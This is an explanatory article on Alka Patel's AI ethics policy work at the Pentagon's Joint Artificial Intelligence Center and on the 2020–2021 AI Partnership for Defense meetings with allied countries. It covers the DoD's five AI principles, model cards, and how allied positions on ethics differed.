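# Alka Patel and the AI Partnership for Defense: shared ethical principles for allied military AI

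## The Pentagon's AI principles and the first allied meeting, February to September 2020

The AI Partnership for Defense is a forum in which defense officials from the United States and allied and partner countries discuss how to adopt artificial intelligence responsibly. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's office for coordinating military AI, launched it in September 2020 with 13 nations. The forum's first subject was AI ethics, and Alka Patel, a lawyer, led policy on that subject at the JAIC from early 2020 to October 2021. She argued that allies should agree on ethical principles as well as on technology. The public evidence is uneven both on whether they did agree and on how much Patel had to do with it.

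The Department of Defense started the JAIC in 2018 to speed up its use of AI. According to the JAIC (2020), by September 2020 the center ran early technology projects, dealt with industry and universities, trained staff, tested systems, and handled international engagement and the application of AI ethics. Having one office handle both international engagement and ethics probably made it easier to combine them. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the center's first director, left in 2020, and Nand Mulchandani was acting director by the time the allies met.

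### The five principles

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the Pentagon announced them on the 24th. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, drafted them. The board advises the Department's leaders but does not speak for them. Its *AI Principles* describes a 15-month study that drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comment. The board held two listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables. It then tested the draft in a classified session and in a tabletop exercise, where participants talk through invented scenarios.

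The Department formed an informal working group on principles and ethics to help the board, and it included officials from what the board called "close partner nations". These officials took part in the group's monthly meetings, according to *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a study of allied views for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some partners had therefore seen the principles being developed before the Pentagon adopted them. But the board credited the working group only with gathering information and promoting cooperation, not with wording the principles.

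The final text appears in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). In plain terms, the five principles are these:

- Responsible: Department staff use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the Department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias in its AI as small as possible.
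- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, how engineers develop it and how it operates, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has well-defined uses, and the Department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the Department designs AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and keeps the ability to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

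They cover combat and non-combat uses alike, from office software to weapons.

The Department changed the board's draft before adopting it. The board had wanted human beings to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, but the Department left out "outcomes." It also replaced the board's call to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people with a call to minimize unintended bias. The board had called for "human or automated" disengagement of systems that showed unintended escalatory behavior, and the Department removed both the reference to escalation and the phrase "human or automated." It broadened one requirement, that technical experts understand the technology, to cover all relevant personnel. Shanahan said that lawyers had made most of the changes and that the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the draft, according to Air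 Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. Leaving out "outcomes" made the Department's commitment weaker than the one the board proposed, but the effect of the other edits is more debatable.

Two features of this text mattered more to allies than the lawyers' edits. First, each principle is a commitment about the Department's own staff or systems, so a foreign ministry could not simply sign it and would have to write a counterpart. Second, much depends on the word "appropriate". Staff must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. Two governments could accept both phrases but set the levels quite differently, so agreeing on the five words was always going to be easier than agreeing on what they required.

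### Patel's task

Shanahan told reporters on 24 February that he had hired someone to lead the work of putting the principles into practice, but did not say who. Within days, Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics* (2020) identified the hire as Alka Patel. In September 2019, Shanahan had attracted some attention by announcing that the JAIC would hire an ethicist. The center's spokesman, Lieutenant Commander Arlo Abrahamson, would not say whether Patel was that ethicist, but said Shanahan had intended to hire a team responsible for the principles and for governance standards.

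Patel has a law degree and an MBA from Duquesne University, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, and she had been a managing director and senior counsel at the Bank of New York Mellon. She then moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where she led the start-up of an $11 million center that paired an industry sponsor with faculty working on AI, data analytics and cybersecurity, according to her speaker's biography for the Thrival Festival. From July 2019 she was also a research intern at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Shanahan said she had "the right blend of technical, policy, legal, and ethics experience", the government-technology news site MeriTalk reported.

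Patel joined the JAIC around January or February 2020. Defense One found that her LinkedIn profile gave January as her start date. Leishman (2021), in *Alka Patel Steps Down as DOD's AI Ethics Policy Chief*, reported in early October 2021 that she had left after 20 months, which suggests February. The Pentagon declined to confirm a date when MeriTalk asked. She was therefore either very new or not yet in post when Shanahan first took the subject to NATO in mid-January.

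The job was to turn five general principles into practices for people in the Department. Patel led a subcommittee on the responsible use of AI, which drew members from across the Department and the military services and met twice in March. The JAIC's policy staff, which she helped lead, were also to produce guidance for buying AI, technical safeguards, organizational controls and training. Lindsey Sheppard, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, welcomed the hiring in comments to the news site Nextgov, which Defense One carried, but was waiting to see whether the new staff would have any influence or end up "effectively sidelined within the bureaucracy".

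The first visible product was a training course. According to FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* (2020), the JAIC planned to train a mixed group of staff as "Responsible AI Champions", who would return to their ordinary jobs, advise their colleagues and report concerns. Microsoft had tried a similar arrangement. Patel ran the pilot for nine weeks with 15 people from across the center, and the JAIC (2020) announced its completion in July. Participants worked through case studies and discussed how the principles applied to their own work. Patel told Weingarten, a MeriTalk reporter, that they came from human resources, acquisition and budgeting as well as from the teams running AI projects. She had wanted "an experiential learning process for the cohort rather than a lecture series", and she intended to extend the course to the whole Department.

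The choice of participants suggests that Patel saw procurement as part of the task, since budget and contracting officers don't work on models but decide what the Department pays for and what it requires of sellers. The JAIC had already put the principles into the statement of work for its first request for proposals under a warfighting project, though it declined to tell FedScoop what guidance it was giving the companies.

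Six months after the Pentagon adopted its AI principles, and shortly before the allied meeting, Patel gave her first interview in the post for FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*. She wanted to make "ethics a natural part of the way we all think", and she objected to leaving it to the technologists: "Frankly, it is all part of our jobs." The JAIC expected to give employees across the Department a detailed guide within another six months, explaining how each principle applied to AI of any kind, from business software to lethal weapons. For the time being, the discussion was mostly taking place inside the JAIC.

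In the published interview, Patel discussed other countries as adversaries and did not discuss allies. She named a global escalation of autonomy in lethal weapons as a top concern, and she acknowledged that ethical work might look like a handicap if rivals accepted fewer constraints. "Ethics is not meant to be an obstacle or slow things down," she said. In the spring and summer of 2020, Shanahan and, later, the JAIC's international staff made the case for taking the principles abroad.

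### Why ethics became a matter for alliances

Shanahan had begun making that case before the United States had its own principles. Speaking to reporters from NATO headquarters in Brussels on 15 January 2020, he said he wanted "digital-age cooperation and interoperability" between the United States and NATO, and a commitment to safe and ethical uses of technology, MeriTalk reported. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together. After two days of talks, he said he had found "far more commonalities than there are differences", above all on the principles of AI and its ethical and lawful use.

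Shanahan was less comfortable with the pace. On the same visit, he said ethical debates had "immobilized" some countries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD AI Leader Wants Closer Collaboration With NATO*. He also saw a "grave danger" of over-regulation, though he granted that such an immature technology brought risks. These complaints seem somewhat at odds with the claim of common ground. Perhaps the simplest reading is that he thought the allies agreed about what responsible use required but disagreed about how long to argue before starting. If so, shared principles would give hesitant governments a practical way to go ahead. Responsible adoption, he said, "will ensure our militaries keep pace with digital modernization and remain interoperable".

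Stanley-Lockman explains how ethics affects whether two armies can fight side by side, which Shanahan did not spell out. Countries with different ethical views may field their systems under different legal authorizations and rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. If one partner believes that another's system rests on legal or ethical assumptions it does not share, the two forces may be unable to operate together, even if their equipment is compatible. There may also be political tension if a country with strict standards contributes less AI to a joint operation and its partners feel that it is not taking its share of the danger. General Denis Mercier, then one of NATO's two supreme commanders, had warned the alliance's leaders in 2018 that legal, ethical and political differences could "endanger our capacity to operate together". Both he and Stanley-Lockman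 were describing a risk, not an operation that had already gone wrong for this reason. The concern is reasonable, because coalitions have long had to work around the limits that members set on their own troops, and AI gives governments new things to limit.

At the February briefing, Shanahan also said his conversations in Europe had shown "much in common" on the safe and ethical use of military AI, in "stark contrast" to Russia and China. In this argument, shared ethics set the US and its European partners apart from those two countries, as well as helping the partners work together. In a passage that Stanley-Lockman quotes, he said the principles opened a path to more cooperation abroad, with interoperability among the goals. The Department had a further motive, since its AI strategy directed the US military to lead in AI ethics, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical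 Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

The only source for all of this is one general's account of his own conversations, and he had an interest in finding agreement. His account explains why the JAIC wanted an allied meeting on ethics, but it is weak evidence of what the allies thought.

### The meeting of 15 and 16 September 2020

Esper announced the partnership on 9 September at a Pentagon symposium on AI. He said more than ten nations would take part, "with a focus on incorporating ethical principles into the AI delivery pipeline" (The Sociable, *JAIC to launch 'first-ever AI partnership for defense'*, 2020). The pipeline is the steps that take a system from design into use. Esper also promised new frameworks and tools for sharing data and developing systems together (Tucker, *New Pentagon Initiative Aims to Help Allies, Contractors Work Together on AI*, 2020).

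The meeting took place online the following week. About 100 officials joined, roughly 20 of them American, according to Breaking Defense. Twelve other countries took part. Six belonged to NATO: Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France and Norway. Australia, Japan and South Korea had defense treaties with the United States outside NATO. Finland, Israel and Sweden had no mutual-defense treaty with the United States at the time but worked closely with it.

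The JAIC had been in touch with 40 to 50 friendly countries, and those that came had responded most eagerly. Of the 29 countries then in NATO besides the United States, 23 were absent; Germany and the Netherlands joined the partnership only in May 2021. Agreement among the 13 countries at the meeting would therefore be weak evidence of what the allies as a whole thought, and weakest for the governments that Shanahan had called immobilized. But Mark Beall, the JAIC's chief of strategy and policy, said that to his knowledge nobody had ever brought this group of countries together "under one banner". Half of the dozen guests were outside NATO, so the alliance could not have done it.

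The delegates discussed ethical principles and military uses of AI on the first day. On the second they turned to implementation, which the JAIC (2020) described as working out best practices for building principles into the delivery pipeline. The Americans had only a pilot course with 15 graduates and some contract language to offer from their own practice, and their guide for the whole Department was still months away. Meeting this early could still be useful, because governments that compare approaches early have less to undo later. The JAIC presented the event as an exchange of lessons, with the United States as host.

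The JAIC's plans for the forum went well beyond ethics. Over the following year it hoped to admit more countries and to create frameworks and tools for sharing data internationally, developing systems cooperatively and strengthening interoperability. It also wanted the forum to be a "marketplace" where governments could trade policy ideas. Beall hoped for three meetings a year, and his personal goal was a framework for pooling data and collaborating on "very powerful, detailed algorithms". "We're starting with policy challenges," he told Breaking Defense, with military technical cooperation to follow over time. Under this plan, countries could begin by discussing ethics before they trusted one another with data. Beall denied that the forum was directed against anybody, although Tucker reported on it in the context of competition with China and Russia.

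In its release, the JAIC wrote of dialogue, shared lessons and future goals, but did not claim that any delegation had adopted the five principles. Stephanie Culberson, the center's head of international AI policy, also described the commitment as a future one, saying in the release that the partners "can commit" jointly to responsible AI in the military systems they design, build and use. She added that doing so would strengthen cooperation and improve the interoperability of the countries' militaries. Patel would take a similar position.

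Beall ran strategy and policy and had worked on international cooperation for 18 months by the time of the meeting. Culberson handled policy toward other countries, and Patel was responsible for ethics policy, which mainly concerned the Department's own conduct. The agenda fell within Patel's field, and the second day's topic was what the JAIC had hired her to do, so her team's work probably informed the American contribution. But the JAIC's release quotes Culberson, Breaking Defense quotes Beall, and neither mentions Patel. She may still have taken part in the sessions, but these two short accounts don't establish whether she spoke, what she presented or whether she helped set the agenda. In November, Harper's *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold* reported that she considered the meeting a success.

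## Patel's case for agreeing on principles as well as technology, late 2020 to 2021

Two months after the first allied meeting, Patel described what she hoped it would lead to. Harper interviewed her for *National Defense*, a defense industry magazine, which published the article on 16 November 2020. The article quotes only a few sentences from her, but they are her clearest published remarks about allies.

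### Values, principles and tools

Patel told Harper that the delegates had shown "alignment in terms of the need for democratic values" and for norms to guide AI from design to use. She said some of the countries had already written their own AI ethics principles and others were still working on theirs. She found it encouraging "to hear that conversation", so she probably attended at least part of the meeting.

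This claim was modest, since almost any democracy would accept that its military AI should reflect democratic values. Patel did not say that the delegations had endorsed the Pentagon's five principles or agreed on common wording, and a government that had not finished its own principles could hardly have agreed to another's.

The United States had long wanted its allies' equipment to work with its own, and Patel saw similar work still to be done on ethics: "With the allies, how do we again align on interoperability of principles?" She didn't define the phrase. Two armies' radios can work together without being the same model, as long as both follow a common signal standard. Similarly, two countries' principles could differ in number and wording and still be compatible, as long as neither country expected to do something in a joint operation that the other ruled out. If that is what she meant,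 the countries still drafting their principles were the most important to talk to, because they could make them compatible from the start.

Patel said "the next question for me" was whether the countries could agree on "specific tools or processes" for developing AI. She presented this as something she would like to explore and did not propose a particular tool.

Her case can be set out in four steps, although she never listed them this way herself:

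1. The allies share democratic values and want their military AI to reflect them. Patel stated this as an observation about the meeting.
2. They make their ethical principles compatible. She asked how to do this, so she evidently thought it desirable and unfinished.
3. They adopt some common tools and processes. She asked whether they could, and she put this after agreement on principles.
4. They come to trust one another's systems. This step is an inference, because she did not mention trust in the published interview. She named it as an aim six months later, when she was talking about companies.

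The first step only partly supports the second. Governments can share democratic values and still disagree about how much human judgment a weapon requires, just as they disagree about policing or surveillance. The third step has a different difficulty. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Harper that the US military was "far ahead of other countries" in thinking through these problems. If he was right, any common tools would probably begin as American ones, and allies might wonder whether they were being asked for their agreement or just expected to adopt American tools.

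### From suppliers to allies

Patel discussed allies again in January 2021, at an online conference held by Defense One. *DoD Incorporating AI Ethics Into Systems Engineering* (2021), a Pentagon news service article carried by the military website MilitarySpot, paraphrases her remarks. She said it was important to discuss AI ethics with allies and partners so that everyone had the same understanding of how ethics affected interoperability. She also said that companies and their employees needed assurance that the military would use their work responsibly, and that they in turn had to build it to ethical standards.

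She developed the point about companies in May, at a conference of the American Council for Technology and Industry Advisory Council (ACT-IAC), which brings together government technology officials and contractors. According to MeriTalk, she said the Department was buying AI from firms that might have their own principles and processes. People usually discussed interoperability in technical terms, but she also saw "a need for a conversation around interoperability from a cultural perspective", as well as one about process and principles. Aligning in these areas was meant to create trust. She was explicitly discussing acquisition, and none of the remarks MeriTalk quoted concerned allies.

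There is still good reason to apply the argument to them. In both cases, the Department depends on a system that somebody else designed under rules the Department did not write, and checking whether the system connects to American equipment is not enough to judge it. The JAIC also treated the two relationships together. *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*, by the JAIC's public affairs staff, put buying AI and the AI Partnership for Defense under one heading, "Partnerships". It described Patel's team as working with industry and allies on the "interoperability of Responsible AI implementation" for technologies that the Department bought or shared. That phrase is close to Patel's own.

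Like the companies that wanted assurance, a country that shares a model with the United States will want to know what American forces intend to do with it.

But the Department has much more power over a supplier than over an ally. It can write its principles into a contract, ask for evidence, and buy elsewhere if the evidence is poor. An allied defense ministry answers to its own government and courts, so the Department can only try to persuade it. A supplier also normally leaves the Department to decide how to use the product. An ally operates its own systems under its own orders, perhaps beside American troops, so the Americans have to trust its judgment as well as its engineering. CSET, the Georgetown center that published Stanley-Lockman's study, saw powerful incentives for countries to collaborate on military AI. It also identified technical, bureaucratic and political barriers, and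 contract language would remove few of the political ones.

### What the JAIC had to share

Patel's team was developing several tools that allies could have used, though she did not tell Harper which ones she had in mind. The most concrete was a model card, a short standard document that records a trained AI model's purpose, how its developers built and tested it, and its limits. The JAIC tried its card, which served the principle of traceability, on Project Salus and wanted eventually to use one in every project.

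The JAIC started Salus in March 2020, weeks after the Pentagon adopted the five principles. Salus combined suppliers' data with government datasets to help US Northern Command and the National Guard see where critical supplies were running short during the pandemic, according to GovCIO's *JAIC is Using Data to Predict Supply Chain Shortages Caused by COVID-19*. It could make forecasts for the whole country or a single zip code, Government Executive's *The Pentagon Will Use AI to Predict Panic Buying, COVID-19 Hotspots* (2020) reported.

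This was a fairly easy first test, since Salus was a domestic system for humanitarian support. A card for a model that identifies targets would be harder to share. The entries most useful to an ally would describe when the model fails, which is also what a military would least want an enemy to learn.

The team was also developing a harms analysis and a risk assessment for use throughout a system's life. A harms analysis normally means working out who a system might hurt and how, and a risk assessment means judging how likely and how serious the damage would be. With a tool like Salus, a leaked forecast of panic buying might itself cause panic buying. At a George Washington University event in April 2021, Patel said her team joined a project while the problem was still "being framed". The team considered the people affected, the possible harms, and the measures that testers would need later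 (Brown, 2021, *How Responsible Artificial Intelligence Is Shaping the Future*). The JAIC hoped to build these tools and matching checkpoints into the Joint Common Foundation, its shared platform for developing AI, so that project teams would encounter them during their ordinary work.

The training was meant to teach people how to read documents of this kind, which are only useful to those who can. Patel planned a second pilot course, this time for the wider Department, in spring 2021. "We are trying to create muscle memory," she said in Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021). She also expected the graduates' reports to help her office improve its policies. The JAIC had also given ethics training to acquisition and product managers in October 2020.

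The JAIC was rewriting its procurement requests to companies to include responsible AI, and it held a workshop on the subject with the World Economic Forum. In the defense authorization act that became law on 1 January 2021, Congress required an assessment of the Pentagon's ability to buy ethically developed AI, and Patel said that section could help her work. Allies could have gained from similar contract terms, because a company selling to several of them would then have had one set of demands to meet.

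Patel did not expect even the American services to do all this in the same way. She said in the JAIC article that the strategy document she was preparing would give central direction on each principle but leave the services "the autonomy necessary to implement these practices". It seems unlikely that she would have asked for more uniformity from Norway or Japan than from the US Navy. By interoperability of principles, she probably meant something like common direction with local methods.

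### An illustration: a model card in an ally's hands

In a hypothetical case, the United States gives an ally a model like Salus that forecasts shortages of food and medicine by district, along with a model card. The JAIC did not list its own card's contents in its article, so the card in this example follows the layout of a similar government form, the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Explainability Template Fillable*. The form has spaces for intended uses, out-of-scope uses, training data, test results and known limitations.

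The ally's officers learn from the card that the model is for planning relief and that policing is out of scope. The developers trained it on sales by American retailers in the spring of 2020. In testing, it issued 100 warnings of a shortage, and 80 were correct, but 160 shortages occurred. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, was therefore 80%. Its recall, the share of real shortages that it caught, was 80 out of 160, or 50%. The officers now know that false alarms are fairly rare, that the model misses half of all shortages, and that nobody has tested it outside the United States.

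They cannot learn from the card how well the model would work at home, where people shop differently and goods travel by other routes. They would have to test it on their own data, and their lawyers would have to say whether they could legally collect that data. They also cannot confirm the American figures without access to the test data or the right to repeat the tests. The card may also be out of date if the Americans have retrained the model since. A detailed card takes more work to keep current, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists a trade-off between informativeness and freshness in a later draft on AI documentation.

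The officers also have to decide whether catching half of all shortages is good enough. An American commander might accept it because some warning is better than none. The ally's ministry might insist on 90% because it fears that local officials will stop watching for shortages themselves. Both could sincerely say that they use only reliable AI, yet read the same document and disagree about what their principles required.

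This example supports Patel's view that allies need to discuss principles as well as tools, but it gives less support to discussing principles first. The card was useful before the two governments had agreed on anything, because the ally's officers could compare the American results with their own standard. Exchanging cards might even help allies find out where their standards differ. But a card's layout depends on what its designers think matters. A ministry that cares particularly about bias would want separate results for different groups of people, and a card with no space for them would be of little use to it. So allies would need at least a rough agreement about what matters before they designed a common card.

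### Patel's part in the allied work

Stephanie Culberson, who ran the JAIC's international policy, made plans for the partnership that partly matched Patel's questions. She told Defense News in *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021) that the members had decided to discuss "building blocks" that were massive undertakings for defense ministries, starting with how they handled data. Ministries gave short talks on how they had dealt with particular problems, and members analyzed case studies together. Culberson wanted to have a way to assess each member's readiness for AI within two years. This would have been the sort of common process Patel had asked about, but Culberson was describing her own plans, and there is no sign in her published remarks that they included Patel's model card or harms analysis.

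On 26 May 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave some official backing to work with allies on responsible AI. Her memo (Department of Defense, 2021) set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice, one of which included cooperation with allies and coalition partners to advance "global norms grounded in shared values". Hicks also created a working council whose members would take training based on Patel's pilot. She gave the council 120 days to recommend changes to acquisition and 150 days to finish a strategy covering all six tenets, but set no separate task or deadline for work with allies.

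At the Pentagon's AI symposium that June, the JAIC held separate panels on responsible AI and international work, the same way it divided its staff. Patel led the panel on responsible AI, with the center's head of acquisition and the director of a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Institute. Culberson led the international panel, with military representatives from Australia, Britain and Singapore, according to JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021). Two days later, Patel joined the center's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, and its testing chief, Jane Pinelis, for an hour-long Pentagon news conference, which DVIDS's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Holds News Conference* (2021) lists. Defense Daily's report quoted only Groen, who discussed decision aids for commanders and other American programs.

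Her other interviews from these months add little about allies. The publisher's summary of *Ethics, Transparency, and AI Policy at the Department of Defense*, a 46-minute AI Today Podcast episode from 25 November 2020, does not mention them. In the Nextgov article, Megan Lamberth, a researcher at Scharre's think tank, said the Pentagon had an opportunity to lead its allies in setting standards, while Patel spoke only about the Department.

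Patel counted international work as part of her job. When she announced her departure on LinkedIn on 1 October 2021, she listed "international dialogues" among her efforts, along with the chance to work with "partners and allies", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD’s Responsible AI Chief Alka Patel Steps Down*. The final version of the strategy Hicks had ordered was due three weeks later.

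## How far the allies agreed, September 2020 to September 2021

After the first meeting, Patel believed that the delegations agreed on the need for democratic values in military AI. The discussions were closed to outsiders, so the best check on her impression is what the allied ministries published, which was little by August 2021. According to Stanley-Lockman's study for CSET, which compared the allies' public documents with the American approach, the United States was still the only country that had adopted ethical principles for military AI.

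### What the allies had written

Stanley-Lockman read documents from six allies and sorted the countries by how much they had made public. France and Australia had "articulated" views, Britain and Canada "emerging" ones, and Germany and the Netherlands "nascent" ones. She called the scale subjective, and a ministry that kept careful rules private would rank low on it. She left out Japan and South Korea, which had published no views. By then 15 countries had joined the United States in the partnership, and the study has little or nothing on the national views of nine of them.

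The documents themselves varied a good deal in standing:

| Ally | Ranking | Main document | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Articulated | *Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence* (2019) and two later ethics opinions | Ministry strategy; the opinions were advisory |
| Australia | Articulated | *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2020) | Workshop report, not an official position |
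| Britain | Emerging | A defense laboratory's "biscuit book" on AI and autonomy (2020) | Introductory guide that nobody had to follow |
| Canada | Emerging | Military Ethics Assessment Framework (2017) | Research on human enhancement, not an official position |
| Netherlands | Nascent | A research organization's report on AI and national security (2020) | Survey of risks |
| Germany | Nascent | A white paper on a planned combat air system | Study by Airbus and a research institute |

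Only the French strategy was a defense ministry's own plan for military AI. The German entry did not come from the government. Germany's Foreign Office led on military AI and treated it mainly as an arms control issue, which left the defense ministry in what Stanley-Lockman called "a backseat role".

Stanley-Lockman found much more agreement than disagreement among the allies. They held that military AI must comply with existing law and that people remain responsible for decisions. They also thought developers should look for ethical risks at the design stage and keep reducing them throughout a system's life. Australia, Britain, Canada, France and the United States all treated responsibility and trustworthiness as central, although none of the five American principles is called trust. She took "reliable" as the nearest equivalent, as the Australian report had done.

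This agreement is real but broad. Stanley-Lockman remarked that democracies find it uncontroversial to declare that they obey the law. Some of the matches in her comparison are also loose. She paired the American commitment to minimize unintended bias in AI with the Canadian heading "equality", which covers whether enhancing soldiers would be fair within the forces, between militaries and in society. She placed the Australian treatment of bias under trust in one table and under governance in another. She warned readers not to mistake a missing principle for a disagreement, and they should be just as careful about taking a shared word as proof of agreement.

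The study therefore supports roughly what Patel had claimed, that the allies agreed on values. It gives less support to the idea that their detailed commitments were already compatible, because most allies had not yet made any.

### Australia's tools without principles

In Patel's account, agreement on principles came before common tools. The Australians had taken a different approach, described in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020). In mid-2019, 104 people from 45 organizations attended a workshop in Canberra, where they posted hypotheses about military AI on an online platform, voted on them and added evidence for or against. The organizers sorted the results into five "facets": responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability.

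These look much like the American principles, but Devitt and colleagues did not offer them for adoption. Participants had noticed that existing sets of ethical principles could contradict one another. The report instead gave developers questions to ask and three tools for managing the answers. The first two were a checklist and a risk matrix, where a project team records each ethical risk, what it will do about it, who is responsible and by when. The third was a formal legal and ethical plan, which the contractor would also have to write for larger programs above a certain level of risk.

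Stanley-Lockman reported that a small Australian company soon followed the method in building Athena AI, a system that identifies hospitals and other sites that forces must not attack. In a release by the Australian Department of Defence (2021), the air force's head of capability suggested applying the tools to Loyal Wingman, a project for an uncrewed aircraft. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* later applied the method to an imagined command system in which one person manages several uncrewed vehicles.

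Australia therefore had the kind of tools Patel was asking about without having adopted any principles for defense. Another ally could use the risk matrix without committing to anything, which makes her order of events look less necessary. But users of a matrix, like users of a model card, still have to decide how much risk is too much.

The Australian method also recommends adopting "contestability" from the government's civilian AI principles, one of the differences that Stanley-Lockman thought worth watching. Under this principle, people whom an AI system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it. If Australia adopted it for defense, an Australian officer might be able to contest a promotion decision that relied on software, while an American colleague assessed by the same software might have no such procedure. Canada's defense department was subject to a civilian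 assessment of government algorithms, and some European countries applied the European Union's data protection law to their armed forces although they did not have to. Most of the differences in the study come from civilian rules that apply to some defense ministries and not others.

### The French test of control

The difference over who controls AI has the most serious consequences for sharing it. France's 2019 strategy set out guidelines for "controlled AI". The French word, *maîtrisée*, means that the state has mastered the technology and can govern it, not that a human operator controls a weapon. Under these guidelines, the ministry wanted to keep its freedom of action, its digital sovereignty and its interoperability with allies.

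American and French officials both wanted AI they could audit, and the Pentagon had made this part of its principle of traceability. The French also tied auditing to national independence. Stanley-Lockman quotes the ministry as writing that France could not accept being "dependent on technologies over which it has no control". The ministry therefore wanted control over the algorithms, the record of how developers had configured them, and the data. The strategy attributed a "stranglehold" on AI to both the United States and China.

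Suppose an American company trains a model to pick out military vehicles in drone footage, and France wants to use it for targeting. Pentagon staff have examined the training data, tested the model for defined uses and made sure they can switch it off, and the model meets all five American principles. The French ministry then asks for the training data and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The company won't release the weights, and American law forbids transferring some of the footage. If the model later mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, French investigators may be unable to find out why. France could reasonably call the model uncontrolled, however accurate it was on average. A model card would not solve the problem, because it describes the training data without providing it.

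The example is hypothetical. Stanley-Lockman argued that restrictions on data rights and transfers could make a system "uncontrolled" by the French definition, if the ministry enforced it, but she did not report that France had rejected an American system on these grounds. The French also planned to set stricter requirements for more critical functions. Weapons counted as critical and had to be auditable, but a program for ordering spare parts might face much looser requirements.

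Stanley-Lockman thought the French concern was partly protectionist, and a government that wants to support its own AI companies has a reason to distrust foreign models. But there is also an ethical argument, because a minister who answers to parliament for a strike needs to be able to investigate what went wrong, and could not do so if a foreign supplier refused to help. Other allies shared the concern. The Australian workshop discussed sovereign capability under the heading of trust, and Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence*, described it as a national priority for military AI. The Dutch report listed dependence on foreign technology companies among its risks.

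The Pentagon was starting to ask related questions about its own suppliers. In May 2021, Hicks told her working council to consider responsible AI when managing supply-chain risk, with a report due in late September. This might have brought the American and French positions closer, but it would not have removed the difficulty, because the United States is itself a foreign supplier to France.

France has still not resolved the conflict between control and cooperation. In its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), the ethics committee of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces recommended training and testing military models on controlled data, as far as possible at "the desired level of sovereignty". It also wanted to preserve interoperability with allies "to the fullest extent possible". The committee accepted that control would cost money but did not say which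 aim should take priority when the two conflict.

### What a disagreement could do to a coalition

Stanley-Lockman thinks gaps like these matter because an ally may refuse to operate beside a system that it judges by different standards, or may feel that its partners are not sharing the danger. The second concern has a basis in French army doctrine, which describes the soldier's responsibility to inflict death "at the risk of his life". Some French officers have asked whether fighting from a safe distance meets that condition. Others could answer that commanders have a duty to protect their troops, so exposing them to avoidable danger would be unethical.

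The question becomes political in a coalition. A technologically advanced ally might contribute AI-enabled surveillance and planning but few soldiers. Its government could consider this generous, while a partner with infantry on the ground could see its own soldiers taking most of the risk. This could happen without either side breaking any of the five principles, which do not cover how allies share danger. In 2021, though, few militaries had enough AI in the field for the problem to arise.

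### From ethics to data and staff

The same 13 countries met again in January 2021 and spent the two days mainly on data. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center Steers International Forum to Advance Military Tech Cooperation* (2021), delegates compared their rules for managing data and worked through scenarios about making data usable for AI, "from the back office to the front lines". They also continued to discuss responsible use and safety.

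Culberson explained the choice of subject to C4ISRNET, a defense technology publication, saying the allies had failed for decades to treat data as a resource. She suggested that if they went to war in Afghanistan again, they would not have all the data they had collected there over 20 years. The members were not developing AI systems together, but she thought that in a few years they might consider a joint system for combining data. She also said she did not want the forum "just to be the U.S. projecting".

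The third meeting, on 26 and 27 May, dealt with recruiting, training and keeping staff who could work with AI. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had joined that month, according to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021). Germany and the Netherlands filled obvious gaps in European membership. Three months later, Stanley-Lockman would rank the Netherlands and Singapore lowest, although the Dutch had sent an exchange officer to the center to work on joint approaches to responsible AI, and Singapore had prepared preliminary principles of its own in March.

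Hicks signed her memo on responsible AI on the day the meeting opened. The tenet that mentioned allies listed them with universities and industry as part of a "national and global" network. In the introduction, according to the text published by the Department of Defense, Hicks wrote that American leadership in military ethics would encourage responsible AI elsewhere and strengthen partnerships. This aim differed somewhat from Patel's interoperability of principles. Hicks expected other countries to follow the American example, whereas Patel had asked how several sets of principles could fit together, which might require the Americans to adjust as well. All the members Hicks named to the working council came from offices within the Department.

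The published accounts suggest that the partnership had not finished with ethics when it turned to data and staff. Eight months after the meeting on ethics, Culberson, the official in charge of the forum, said in the May release that interoperability required "a shared ethical framework to drive responsible AI". She listed this with organizational reforms, new policies and joint infrastructure, all of which the members still had to work on. The JAIC published no common text from any of the three meetings and no list of points on which the delegations had differed.

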